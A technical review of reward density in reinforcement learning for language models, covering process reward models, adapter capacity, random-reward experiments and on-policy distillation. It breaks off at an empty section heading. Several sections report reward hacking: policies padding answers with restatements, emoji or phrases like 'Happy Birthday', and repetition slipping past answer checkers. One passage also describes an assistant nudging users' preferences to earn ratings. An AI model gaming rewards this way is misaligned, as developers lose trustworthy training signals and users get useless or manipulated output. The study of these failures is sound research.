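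The maximum information per token can also fall during a run. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's average answer grew roughly steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000, which cut that maximum by a factor of 18. When length grows in proportion to the number of answers already written, total tokens grow with the square of that number, so a hundred times the compute produces only about ten times as many graded answers.

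Ord suspects that getting so little information from each episode will make models' abilities narrower. Reinforcement learning would still produce great skill at the tasks developers choose, but fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with pretraining. Ord points to DeepMind's Atari agents, for which training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Too little information is only one possible explanation for such narrowness, because training on a narrow set of tasks could produce narrow skills even if every token had a score.

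### How far developers can raise the limit

Sampling more answers to the same question adds information, but often less than one bit per answer. If a question has one correct final answer, K attempts supply at most log₂(K + 1) bits, because the grades can only show which of the attempted answers is right, or that none is. For 16 attempts, that is 4.1 bits rather than 16. If those attempts produced only three different final answers, the limit is 2 bits. This limit does not apply to programs, because many different programs can pass the same tests, so one program's grade does not determine the others.

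Graded rewards can also provide more information per episode. A score with 16 distinguishable levels can carry 4 bits, and a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. A more fundamental change would be to learn from the rest of the episode. An agent working on a long task reads test results and error messages, but a plain policy-gradient update never trains the model to predict them. Thinking Machines Lab notes that an algorithm could extract more from each episode by learning to predict its observations, so the limit of about one bit may apply only to policy-gradient methods.

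### Evidence from very small adapters

If outcome rewards supply so few bits, a model should be able to store what it learns from them in very few parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can test this because it freezes the model's weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while a rank-1 adapter for it trains one column and one row, or 8,192 numbers. A rank-16 adapter trains 16 such pairs.

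Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each. At no more than one bit per answer, the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has 3 million parameters, and earlier research suggests that a network can store about 2 bits in each, so the adapter should have enough capacity. As predicted, it matched full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. In supervised training on large datasets, low-rank adapters fell behind full fine-tuning after a number of steps that depended on their rank. At the same rate per answer, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million training answers supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes.

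Much smaller adapters also work. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used fixed random matrices to spread a few trained parameters over the whole model. With 13 parameters and GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and with 120 parameters it reached 95%. Supervised fine-tuning with the same numbers of parameters reached only 83% and 84%.

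These results support the claim that outcome training needs little capacity, but they weaken the claim that a shortage of bits limits it. Thirteen parameters of 16 bits each can store at most 208 bits. The training run used 7,500 problems, four answers per problem and three passes over the data, so its rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits. The model made most of its gain while storing less than 0.3% of that amount.

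A likely explanation is that the model could already solve these problems and mainly had to change how it answered. Morris and colleagues suggest this, giving longer answers as one example. In a second set of their results, which uses baselines from earlier work, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training, so some of the 15-point gain probably reflects the prompt and answer format. On six mathematics benchmarks, most of them harder than GSM8K, training 13 parameters achieved about two thirds of the average gain from full fine-tuning. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and all the tests were in mathematics.

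Other experiments suggest that parameter counts are a poor measure of what an adapter can learn. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) found that methods which only rescale parts of the model failed under outcome rewards, while a rank-1 adapter scored 40.5, compared with 42.5 for standard LoRA. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) found that GRPO was stable at low ranks but collapsed abruptly at high ones, even with larger batches and groups. If storage were all that mattered, an adapter with spare capacity should do no worse, so the shape of the updates must matter too.

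### Do denser rewards need larger adapters?

The bit-counting argument also implies that denser feedback should need a higher LoRA rank, since there is more to store. Mark Gernitis tested this in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a project for Stanford's reinforcement learning course. Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics with GRPO, using three setups that differed only in the reward. One scored the final answer, one used a process reward model to score each step, and one used Qwen3-8B to score each token. Gernitis ran each setup at five ranks and with full fine-tuning, with three random seeds for each, making 54 runs in total. The untrained model scored 37.5%.

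| Reward | Accuracy at rank 1 | Accuracy with full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 55.0% | 55.3% |
| Each step (at its peak) | 46.7% | 48.3% |
| Each token | 42.7% | 42.0% |

Rank made no clear difference with any reward. However, the test used only 100 evaluation problems, which leaves a margin of about five points, and each run trained on only 1,600 answers. A longer run might have used up the capacity of a rank-1 adapter.

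The project gave a clearer result on stability. The step-scored runs fell to roughly zero accuracy after 60 to 80 training steps, at every rank, while runs with the other two rewards stayed stable. Gernitis computed each advantage by adding up the scores of all remaining steps, so the model could collect more reward by writing more steps. The spread of advantages grew to about nine times its normal size before answers began to lengthen. Eventually the answers hit the length limit without giving a result. The densest reward did not cause this, because its token scores were not added up and its teacher finished its answers.

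Larger experiments also show that a dense signal can fit in a small adapter. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) distilled models trained by reinforcement learning into rank-32 adapters, using only 100 problems, and matched the original models' accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks for all four model pairs. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) used Morris and colleagues' method to distill a teacher trained on the same task. The students kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's performance and, on mathematics, earned about 10% more reward than direct reinforcement learning with the same kind of adapter and number of steps.

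The evidence on the other side is weaker. In Thinking Machines' distillation experiments, a rank-32 adapter trailed full fine-tuning by 6% after on-policy distillation. It had already trailed by 13% after the earlier supervised stage, so the 6% gap may be left over from that stage. The number of bits a signal could carry seems to be a poor guide to how much a model has to store.

### Improvement without information

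The amount of information in a reward is also a poor guide to how much a model improves. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded answers at random and proved that such rewards carry zero bits about which answers are correct. They then used these rewards to train checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released saved versions from throughout its training. One checkpoint, from early in the final stage before post-training, started at 13.5% on synthetic arithmetic problems and gained an average of 26.8 percentage points. Four of its eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%.

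The effect varied widely across twelve checkpoints from that stage, with average changes ranging from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8. The starting model mattered. When Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints on identical answers with identical random rewards, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 points and the earlier one 2.9. The prompt also mattered. One checkpoint reached as much as 68.5% when a mathematics instruction preceded meaningless random tokens, but never passed 23% without the instruction. Training apparently improved the model's use of skills it already had.

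The H(p) bound therefore limits how much information a reward can give a model about which answers are right, however long the answer is. It does not limit how much the model's score can rise, because part of the rise may not depend on that information. It also does not imply that the extra bits in a dense signal are useful, or even correct.

### Are the extra bits the right ones?

Defenders of outcome rewards argue that the few bits these rewards supply are more useful than the many in a written example. Next-token training pushes a model to match every word of an example, including phrasing irrelevant to solving the problem, while a pass/fail result depends only on success. Morris and colleagues add that repeated sampling separates useful features from irrelevant ones. Useful features are more common in rewarded answers, so their effect accumulates, while the effects of irrelevant features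 cancel out. A written example doesn't show which features matter, so the model has to learn all of it.

This fits their finding that supervised fine-tuning needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. But the supervised model in that comparison also learned from text it had not written, which could explain part of the difference.

Another argument for the same view is that training a model on its own successful answers usually works less well than reinforcement learning, although it computes a loss on every token. The bounds in *sft v rl* show why this is weak evidence. At a pass rate of 0.01, a successful answer carries 6.6 bits but takes about 100 attempts to find, so each attempt yields about 0.07 bits, slightly less than the 0.08 bits from using the failures as well. Because filtering gives every token in an answer the same advantage, 1 if the answer is correct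 and 0 if it is wrong, the per-token loss contains no more information about success than an outcome reward does.

The experiment by Zhu and colleagues is a better test because its token scores came from a separate teacher. Distillation beat direct reinforcement learning, which should not have happened in such a small adapter if most of those scores had been noise for the task. The argument therefore applies well to general text but much less well to a teacher that has already learned the task. It also assumes that the outcome reward measures what the developer wants. A learned reward model supplies just as few bits, but Gao and colleagues showed that optimizing against one eventually makes answers worse because the policy learns to exploit its errors.

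A further argument distinguishes variance from bias. Variance is random error, which shrinks as training averages over more answers. Bias is systematic error, which stays the same however many answers there are. Suppose the correct advantage for a token is +0.1. An outcome reward estimates it without bias but with random error of typical size 1. A teacher has random error of only 0.1, but consistently scores this token 0.2 too low. The expected squared errors after n answers are

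outcome reward: 1/n

teacher: 0.04 + 0.01/n

The teacher's estimate is more accurate for the first 25 or so answers, and the outcome reward is more accurate after that. With unlimited data, the teacher's estimate settles at −0.1, so training makes a good token less likely. This example uses invented numbers, but it shows how a dense signal can speed up early learning and still harm a long training run.

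This fits DeepSeek's PPO runs, which improved with less reliance on a network's intermediate predictions, even though that usually makes advantages noisier. But outcome methods are also biased, because checkers make mistakes and because clipping and GRPO's division by the standard deviation both distort the average update. Halving the random error also takes four times as many answers, and no practical amount of averaging helps with a solution that the model almost never samples. A slightly biased teacher can therefore be the better choice when compute is limited, if its errors are small compared with what the student still has to learn.

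## Scoring each reasoning step: process reward models in reinforcement learning

A process reward model, or PRM, is a second language model that scores each reasoning step in a solution. Its scores carry more information than a pass/fail result, but they also reflect the PRM's own systematic errors. The first PRMs were built to check solutions and choose among them, and they did this well, but training a policy against their scores has been much harder.

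### Rewarding reasoning that people endorse

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, used a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model to compare feedback on each reasoning step with feedback on only the final answer on GSM8K. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems answered wrongly, and trace error, the share of correct answers that rest on at least one wrong step. Checking only the final answer cannot detect trace errors. For example, one of their models got the right number of face masks after writing that "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day".

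Without a reward model, reinforcement learning on outcomes gave a final-answer error of 23.5%, about the same as the 22.3% from imitating human solutions. Its trace error was much higher, at 19.8% compared with 11.4% for imitation.

Uesato and colleagues then trained two reward models. For the process version, annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, and all steps from there on counted as incorrect. For the outcome version, the researchers labelled every step by whether the final answer was right. When they used these models both in reinforcement learning and to pick among 96 solutions at test time, final-answer error fell to 12.9% with the process version and 12.7% with the outcome version. Trace error fell to 3.8% and 3.4% respectively, a difference well within the noise.

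The two versions performed alike partly because the outcome version had learned to judge steps. It agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognize a sound step more easily than compute the final answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer.

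Part of the argument for step feedback was that it helps human oversight. People can reward only the steps they understand, so training favours reasoning that people can follow. Step feedback also weakens the incentive to tamper with the ratings. An assistant rewarded for users' total satisfaction can get more reward by nudging them toward preferences that are easy to satisfy. If people judge each action separately, the assistant isn't rewarded for an action's effect on later ratings.

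That argument holds only if training uses each step's score for that step alone. Uesato and colleagues did this by having the model propose 96 candidates at every step and the PRM pick the best one, then training the model to imitate the resulting solutions. An algorithm that also credits a step with the scores of later steps restores the incentive to tamper.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected far more labels for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Their dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 human judgments of individual steps in model-written solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. They scored each solution by multiplying together the PRM's probabilities that each step was correct. When the PRM chose the best of 1,860 solutions per problem, it was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote.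 They argued that step feedback is also safer, because it directly rewards reasoning people endorse. But they used the PRM only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

### Step labels from sampled continuations

Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced them in *Math-Shepherd*. Their method stops a solution after a given step, has a model finish it several times, and scores the step by the fraction of attempts that reach the known answer. If six of eight attempts succeed after one step and only one of eight after the next, the scores are 0.75 and 0.125, and the mistake is probably in the second of these steps. A simpler version marks a step as correct if any attempt succeeds.

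These labels measure the chance of eventual success, which can differ from whether a step is correct. With eight continuations, the simpler rule labels a wrong step "correct" 57% of the time if the model recovers from it in 10% of continuations. It labels a sound step "incorrect" 66% of the time if the problem is so hard that only 5% of continuations succeed. The method also needs 80 extra continuations to label a ten-step solution. OmegaPRM, a later variant, uses tree search to produce such labels at scale. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead uses labels from the proof checker Lean to train a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary language, which extends step labels to problems without a single final answer.

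*Math-Shepherd* also tested its scores as rewards. PPO with step rewards raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Training with step rewards can therefore work, although later experiments showed one way it can fail.

### Why adding up step scores rewards padding

Researchers combine the same step scores differently when choosing among finished answers than when training a policy. To choose an answer, they usually multiply the step scores or take the lowest one, so a single bad step gives the whole answer a low score. In reinforcement learning, they normally add the scores, crediting each step with its own reward plus the rewards of all later steps.

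Suppose a PRM gives 0.9 to each step of a correct five-step solution, and 0.95 to a sentence that only restates the question, because the restatement is true. A correct final answer adds 5 points.

| Answer | Sum of step scores | Sum with final-answer reward | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 5 steps | 4.5 | 9.5 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| The same plus 10 restatements | 14.0 | 19.0 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
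| 30 restatements and no answer | 28.5 | 28.5 | 0.21 | 0.95 |

The answer that never solves the problem has the highest total score, and adding more restatements raises that score further. The PRM scored each step correctly here. The problem comes from summing positive scores when the policy controls the number of steps, as in Gernitis's step-scored runs.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) observed this during training in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on mathematics, giving 5 points for a correct answer and adding the scores of a PRM with *Math-Shepherd*-style labels. The model learned to write many short, useless steps, which eventually became single words or an emoji. One such answer received a total reward of 146.42.

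Accuracy on MATH fell from 24.9% before training to 11.2% after one pass over the data. With the correctness reward alone, it rose to 30.6%. Adding an outcome reward model made no difference, probably because it only estimated the correctness that the answer checker already measured.

Normalizing step scores within a group of answers, as GRPO does with outcome rewards, delayed the failure. DeepSeek had used this approach in *DeepSeekMath*, where step rewards did slightly better than outcome rewards. A step must score above the average to get a positive reward, but restatements tend to do so. In the runs by Gao and colleagues, normalized step rewards reached 29.7% after two passes and fell to 12.4% after five.

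Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies, which they called Clip and Delta. With r(k) for the PRM's score after step k and η for a chosen threshold:

Clip: reward for step k = min( r(k) − η, 0 )

Delta: reward for step k = r(k) − r(k+1)

Clip gives nothing for a good step and a penalty for a poor one, so padding a solution with extra steps cannot earn reward. Delta gives each step its own score minus the next step's, r(k) − r(k+1), except that the last step gets no PRM reward and the one before it keeps its full score. When the rewards from step k onward are added, the later scores cancel, leaving r(k) plus the reward for a correct answer. The PRM's contribution to this total therefore depends only on the score of step k, much as in the 2022 DeepMind experiments.

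Together, the remedies brought the small model to 31.4%. Across six Qwen models, they beat the correctness reward alone by an average of 0.4 percentage points when the model always chose its most likely token, and 1.2 points when it sampled. Pass@16 barely changed. The dense signal no longer did harm, but the gains were small given the work of training a PRM and running it on every rollout.

### DeepSeek's objections and the collapse in PURE

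DeepSeek also tried process rewards while developing R1 and abandoned them. *DeepSeek-R1* lists three obstacles. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels can be poor and human labeling does not scale. Third, a learned PRM "inevitably" leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes further resources. DeepSeek published no measurements of these attempts and added that its failure did not show the method to be unworkable. The hacking objection applies to any learned reward, but the problems of defining and judging steps come from rewarding individual steps and do not arise with an outcome reward.

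In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the reward hacking came from the PRM itself and how much from summing its rewards. They trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to train Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. With summed rewards, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, its average score on five benchmarks had fallen to around 30, from 39.5 before training. A version that also received a correctness reward on a tenth of the problems collapsed just as early.

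One wrong answer from training shows how this happened. It began with three planning steps, followed by six solution steps that contained errors. Under summation, the planning steps received advantages of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82 (before subtracting any baseline), while most of the solution steps received negative advantages, so the model learned to plan and to avoid solving the problem.

Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum. If step w has the lowest score, the return for step t is

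G(t) = r(w) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, because those steps led to it. Later steps get nothing. In practice, the software multiplies each score by a weight proportional to e^(−r/T), where r is the score and T is 0.1, so the lowest score receives nearly all the weight. For the wrong answer above, every step had a negative advantage, and the first incorrect step had the largest penalty, −0.32.

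The same PRM could now train the model. With only step rewards, the model averaged 49.3 on the five benchmarks, compared with 48.3 with correctness rewards. Runs with a PRM also needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on a MATH test. Adding correctness rewards for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3.

That last gain is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all of it came from AMC23, a test with only 40 questions. On the other four benchmarks, the lead over correctness rewards was under one point. Two other starting models provide better evidence, with leads of more than three points even without AMC23. The speed comparison also leaves out the effort of collecting the 800,000 human labels. Cheng and colleagues tested the best saved version of each run, so a run that later failed could still score well.

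Every run that used only the PRM eventually failed. In the main example, the true success rate fell sharply from step 270 while the PRM's reward kept rising. The model had learned to write "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. The lowest-score column in the table above shows the weakness, since an answer made entirely of safe steps gets a good minimum score. The PRM scores each step from the preceding text, so the score doesn't depend on whether a solution follows. Taking the minimum removed the reward for length but did not penalize a missing answer.

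Step rewards can also favor answers with too few steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, suggests rewarding each step with the logarithm of the probability that it is correct. These rewards add up to the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, and each is at most zero, so an extra step lowers the total unless it is certain to be correct. This removes the incentive to pad an answer, but it may encourage the model to leave out useful steps. Cheng and colleagues saw a related failure when their baseline penalized answers with more steps. Their model learned to put its entire solution into one enormous step, which made the PRM useless.

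Another of their runs collapsed because of the answer checker. They doubled the weight of the step rewards and kept the correctness reward. At step 361, some long, highly repetitive answers began to pass the check, and accuracy crashed within five updates. Marking such answers as wrong helped little, because the model learned to produce forms of repetition that their detector missed. The PRM's training data contained no such repetition, and the PRM did not catch it either.

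PURE's stable version keeps the position and score of the worst step and discards nearly all the rest of the dense signal. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) goes further by using a fixed PRM only to find the first wrong step, and reports that this works better than earlier methods that optimized the scores themselves. Much of the useful information in step feedback may be about where an answer went wrong.

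Better labels may not solve the problem either. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) distilled a language model's judgments into a PRM without using step labels or known answers. The policy quickly learned to exploit a PRM trained on ground-truth labels, while training with the unsupervised PRM as a reward was more robust. A PRM's accuracy on ordinary solutions is apparently a poor guide to how it scores the strange ones that a policy discovers.

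### Paying for progress

Reinforcement learning had met the padding problem long before language models. In one experiment from the 1990s, an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned reward for moving toward a goal but paid nothing for moving away, so it rode in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which extra rewards avoid such loops. They let Φ(s) be any score for a situation s, called its potential, and paid the agent for changes in it:

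F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the situation after the action, and γ discounts later rewards. With γ = 1, the extra rewards over a whole answer are

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(end) − Φ(last)] = Φ(end) − Φ(s₀)

If Φ(end) is zero, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀) for every answer to the prompt. Adding the same number to every answer's reward doesn't change which answer is best, so the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the task, no other form of extra reward that depends on the situation and action guarantees this.

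Suppose Φ is the estimated chance of solving the problem, and it starts at 0.4. A useful step raises Φ to 0.7 and gets a reward of +0.3. A restatement leaves Φ at 0.7 and gets 0. An arithmetic slip lowers Φ to 0.1 and gets −0.6. Ending the answer there sets Φ to 0 and gets −0.1, so these rewards total −0.4. They also total −0.4 for a correct solution, which gets an additional reward of 1 for its answer.

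If training credits a step with all later rewards, potential-based shaping adds −Φ(s) to that credit, where s is the situation before the step. The step cannot affect this amount, so shaping acts as a baseline and only reduces noise. It speeds learning, especially in algorithms that rely on a prediction of the outcome instead of waiting for it, but it does not change which answers count as right. The theorem guarantees only that the best possible policy stays the same, and a real run with limited data and clipped updates may end with a different policy.

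The guarantee also does not cover process rewards in general. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents them as a direct application of potential-based shaping and describes PRMs as harder to hack than outcome models. But potential-based shaping requires rewarding the change in a score and setting the final potential to zero, and most of the failed runs used the scores themselves as rewards. Even Delta falls outside the theorem, because its remaining r(k) term depends on the step just taken.

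In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) rewarded each step by how much it changed the chance that a separate model, the prover, would finish correctly. If the prover were the policy itself, these rewards would only rescale the advantages that outcome training already estimates. A very strong or very weak prover can't distinguish good steps from bad ones, because it succeeds or fails whatever the step. Reinforcement learning with these dense rewards was five to six times more sample-efficient and more than 6% more accurate than with an outcome reward model. Crediting each step with only its own progress avoids the padding incentive but also gives up Ng and colleagues' guarantee, since the rewards may favor steps that help the prover but that the policy cannot use.

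### Token rewards without token labels

Other methods derive dense rewards from labels on whole answers. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, or PRIME, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that is itself a language model, π_φ, and compared it with a fixed reference copy. Chen, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, set out the same construction. The reward for a token has the form of the per-token penalty in RLHF, with the reward model in place of the policy:

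r(yₜ) = β · ln( π_φ(yₜ) / π_ref(yₜ) )

The sum of these rewards over the answer is R, and σ(R) is the predicted probability that the answer is correct. Training adjusts π_φ until that prediction fits the checker's results. The method does not require step labels or a definition of a step.

PRIME also addresses DeepSeek's objection about retraining. Its reward model only needs to know whether final answers are correct, so it can keep learning from each new batch of rollouts and adapt as the policy produces unfamiliar text. When Cui, Yuan and colleagues froze the reward model instead, its accuracy on the policy's answers declined. With updates, PRIME took 40% as many steps as training with outcome rewards to reach the same training reward, and its final training reward was 6.9% higher.

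The long-run benefit is less certain. In Cheng and colleagues' evaluation, the released PRIME model averaged 48.9 and their own model, trained with correctness rewards alone, averaged 48.3, although the two models were trained differently. They also note that PRIME still depends heavily on the checker. PRIME spreads outcome information across tokens and cannot identify a mistake that never affected a verdict.

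RLHF researchers have tried similar redistribution. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Chan, Sun and colleagues split the reward model's single score among tokens in proportion to their attention weights, the internal weights the reward model used to combine them. They showed that this is equivalent to potential-based shaping, so it preserves the best policy. In their experiments, it also made learning faster and more stable. In *DPO Meets PPO*, Zhong and colleagues first trained a model on preference pairs, then used log-ratios like PRIME's as token rewards. Their method beat ordinary PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark where a model judges the answers.

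Neither method makes the original preferences more accurate. If the reward model scores long or flattering answers too highly, redistribution gives the policy a more precise signal about which tokens produce the inflated score. The over-optimization that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured could then occur sooner.

### Does outcome feedback need more data?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) questioned whether step labels have any basic statistical advantage. Their main theorem in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* is that learning from outcomes is no harder than learning from step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. The usual worry about learning from outcomes is that the data must contain whole trajectories like those of the policy one wants to learn, and the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with length.

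They study learning from a fixed dataset of trajectories, each labelled only with its total reward. They assume that this total is the sum of hidden step rewards, each depending only on the current situation and action, and that the learner's candidate reward functions include the true one. They also assume coverage, meaning that any situation and action the target policy reaches must appear in the data at least 1/C as often as under that policy.

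The learner fits step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals, then treats them as if someone had labelled every step. Its errors on individual steps might cancel out in the data but add up under a new policy. The proof's central lemma shows that the error under the new policy is at most the error on the data times C and a polynomial in the number of steps, so it can't grow exponentially.

The coverage assumption is the difficult one to satisfy for language models. Suppose a task has 20 yes/no choices and the data comes from coin flips. In a game where each position can be reached by many routes, any particular choice may appear in half the data, so C is 2. In text, the state is everything written so far, so the last choice of one particular solution appears in about one in a million trajectories, and C is about a million. Outcome labels remain competitive with step labels under the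 theorem, but both may need an impractical amount of data.

Polynomial factors can also be large, since the square of 100 steps is 10,000. The theorem is therefore consistent with the faster learning in PURE and PRIME, and with the earlier limit of about one bit per episode. It suggests that step labels offer no exponential advantage, and Jia and colleagues conclude that any observed gap probably comes from the algorithms. PURE supports part of that conclusion, because training with the same PRM produced either a collapse or a good model, depending on how the algorithm combined the PRM's scores.

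They also prove that any policy's advantage function can serve as a valid process reward. In text, an action only appends words, so this advantage is a change in the chance of success, which is the same as Ng and colleagues' formula.

### Step rewards for agents

Agents that use tools or browse websites have made step rewards more attractive, because these agents usually take dozens of steps and receive a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end (*SLEA-RL*, 2026). Each turn is a natural unit to score, which removes one of DeepSeek's objections, but turns are harder to judge than steps in mathematics. Opening the wrong file may be a mistake or a sensible way to learn something, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that one usually has to estimate an action's value from the eventual outcome.

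AgentPRM, one of the methods in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), estimates that value without sampling many continuations. It keeps a prediction V of future reward and, after each step, moves it toward the prediction for the next situation:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α · [ rₜ + γ · V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) ]

If V is 0.5 before a step and 0.7 after it, with no immediate reward, a discount factor γ of 1 and a learning rate α of 0.1, the earlier prediction rises to 0.52. Another method in the survey, TARL, has a language model judge every turn. ITPO derives turn rewards from outcomes alone, as PRIME does for tokens, and performed about as well as separately trained judges with a fraction of the computation. The implicit rewards used for reasoning assume that an action always leads to the same next text. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) extends them to environments whose responses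 are partly random.

Several methods from 2026 no longer add step scores to the reward. *DeltaTTG* (2026) trains a meter to estimate how much effort a task still needs, freezes it, and uses changes in its reading to divide the outcome's credit among steps. *C3* (2026) starts from ordinary token advantages and corrects only the positive ones that fall on undesirable behaviour, such as a bad action in a run that succeeded anyway. These designs limit how much a policy can gain by exploiting the step scorer's errors, because the outcome still supplies the credit. They do not remove those errors, and a frozen meter can become less accurate as the policy changes. *VeriGate* (2026) likewise warns against using PRM scores as the primary reward and uses a verifier to gate step-level supervision in GRPO.

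*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* proposes replacing the learned scorer with programs. If an operation declares its input and output types, software can check each use of it without predicting anything. Individual steps can then be checked as reliably as final answers, but only for properties that someone can specify. A type check, for example, doesn't show whether a correctly typed action is useful.

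Rewards can also be too dense for agents. *HISR* (2026) argues that rewards for every turn are often too fine-grained to be reliable, so it rewards longer segments that match the task's sub-goals. It then weights each segment by its importance, judged in hindsight from the whole episode. The underlying segment rewards still tended to favour the later parts of an episode.

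## A teacher that scores every token: the Qwen3 and Thinking Machines experiments

A process reward model scores whether each step is right, but step labels are hard to produce and the scores are easy to exploit. On-policy distillation instead scores each token the student writes by how likely the teacher was to write it, so it needs no step labels, reward model or answer checker. In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team and Thinking Machines both reported that the method matched or beat reinforcement learning with a tenth of the compute or less. Neither comparison includes the compute used to train the teacher.

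### From log-probabilities to advantages

In each training step, the student writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the software records the probability it gave each token. The teacher then processes the same text. Because the text already exists, one pass through the teacher's network gives the probabilities of all the tokens, which is much cheaper than having the teacher write an answer. Each token's advantage is

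Aₜ = ln π_teacher(yₜ) − ln π_student(yₜ)

where both probabilities depend on the prompt and the text so far. The update itself is the same as in reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines notes that if a program already has a KL penalty toward a starting model, a developer only has to change one line, replacing the starting model with the teacher.

Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.5. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is ln(0.05/0.5) = −2.30, and the token becomes less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is ln(0.6/0.5) = +0.18, and the token becomes slightly more likely. The advantage for this token can't exceed ln(1/0.5) = +0.69, but it has no lower limit. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) found this asymmetry in practice in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation*. Most advantages were close to zero, while a long tail of large negative ones made the updates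 noisy.

A penalty also does little to promote the right token. When an update makes one token less likely, it raises the raw scores of the others in proportion to the probabilities the student already gives them. If the student gives 0.5 to one wrong token, 0.49 to another and 0.01 to the right one, penalizing the first raises the other wrong token's score 49 times as much as the right token's.

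*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, 2026) studies this problem theoretically. The teacher's preferred tokens can remain unobserved if the student writes the text and the teacher provides only the probability of each sampled token. Having the teacher write the text reveals those preferences. Comparing the full next-token distributions also helps, but with reverse KL the correction toward the right token is still scaled by the student's probability for that token, here 0.01. Jia and colleagues therefore switched to forward KL wherever the advantage was zero or negative. With an 8-billion-parameter student that had received only brief preparatory training, ordinary on-policy distillation lowered average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 36.5% to 34.8%, while their version raised it to 43.1%.

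### Why the discount is zero

Thinking Machines sets the discount factor for later rewards to zero, so each token's advantage depends only on that token. If the student and teacher give the same probability to an opening that leads to a dead end fifty tokens later, the opening gets an advantage of zero, and any penalty falls on the later tokens.

The exact gradient of reverse KL over a whole answer includes those later terms. Thinking Machines acknowledges that a discount above zero is more mathematically correct, but found that it did not improve performance. A zero discount also removes the direct incentive to change an answer's length, the incentive that caused training with summed step rewards to collapse. Because a token's score does not depend on how the answer ends, training can use unfinished answers.

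The teacher's scores measure how well each token fits the preceding text, not whether the answer is correct. In one of Thinking Machines' examples, a trick question asks how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan. The answer is zero because they melt, but the student treated it as an arithmetic problem and got it wrong. The teacher, which solves the problem correctly, gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the text before it.

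### Earlier versions of the idea

The approach comes from imitation learning in robotics and games. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger, an algorithm in which the learner acts, an expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on those corrections. The method was tested on a racing game and *Super Mario Bros.*

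Two methods from 2023 applied this idea to language models. Generalized knowledge distillation (GKD), from *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, trains a student on its own outputs and allows different measures of the gap to the teacher. In one experiment on GSM8K, a student that started at 14.4% overtook its teacher, a model of the same size that scored 20.5%. *MiniLLM* argued for reverse KL because forward KL can push a small student to cover more of the teacher's behaviour than it has capacity for. The student then also puts probability on text the teacher would almost never write.

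### Qwen3's tenfold saving

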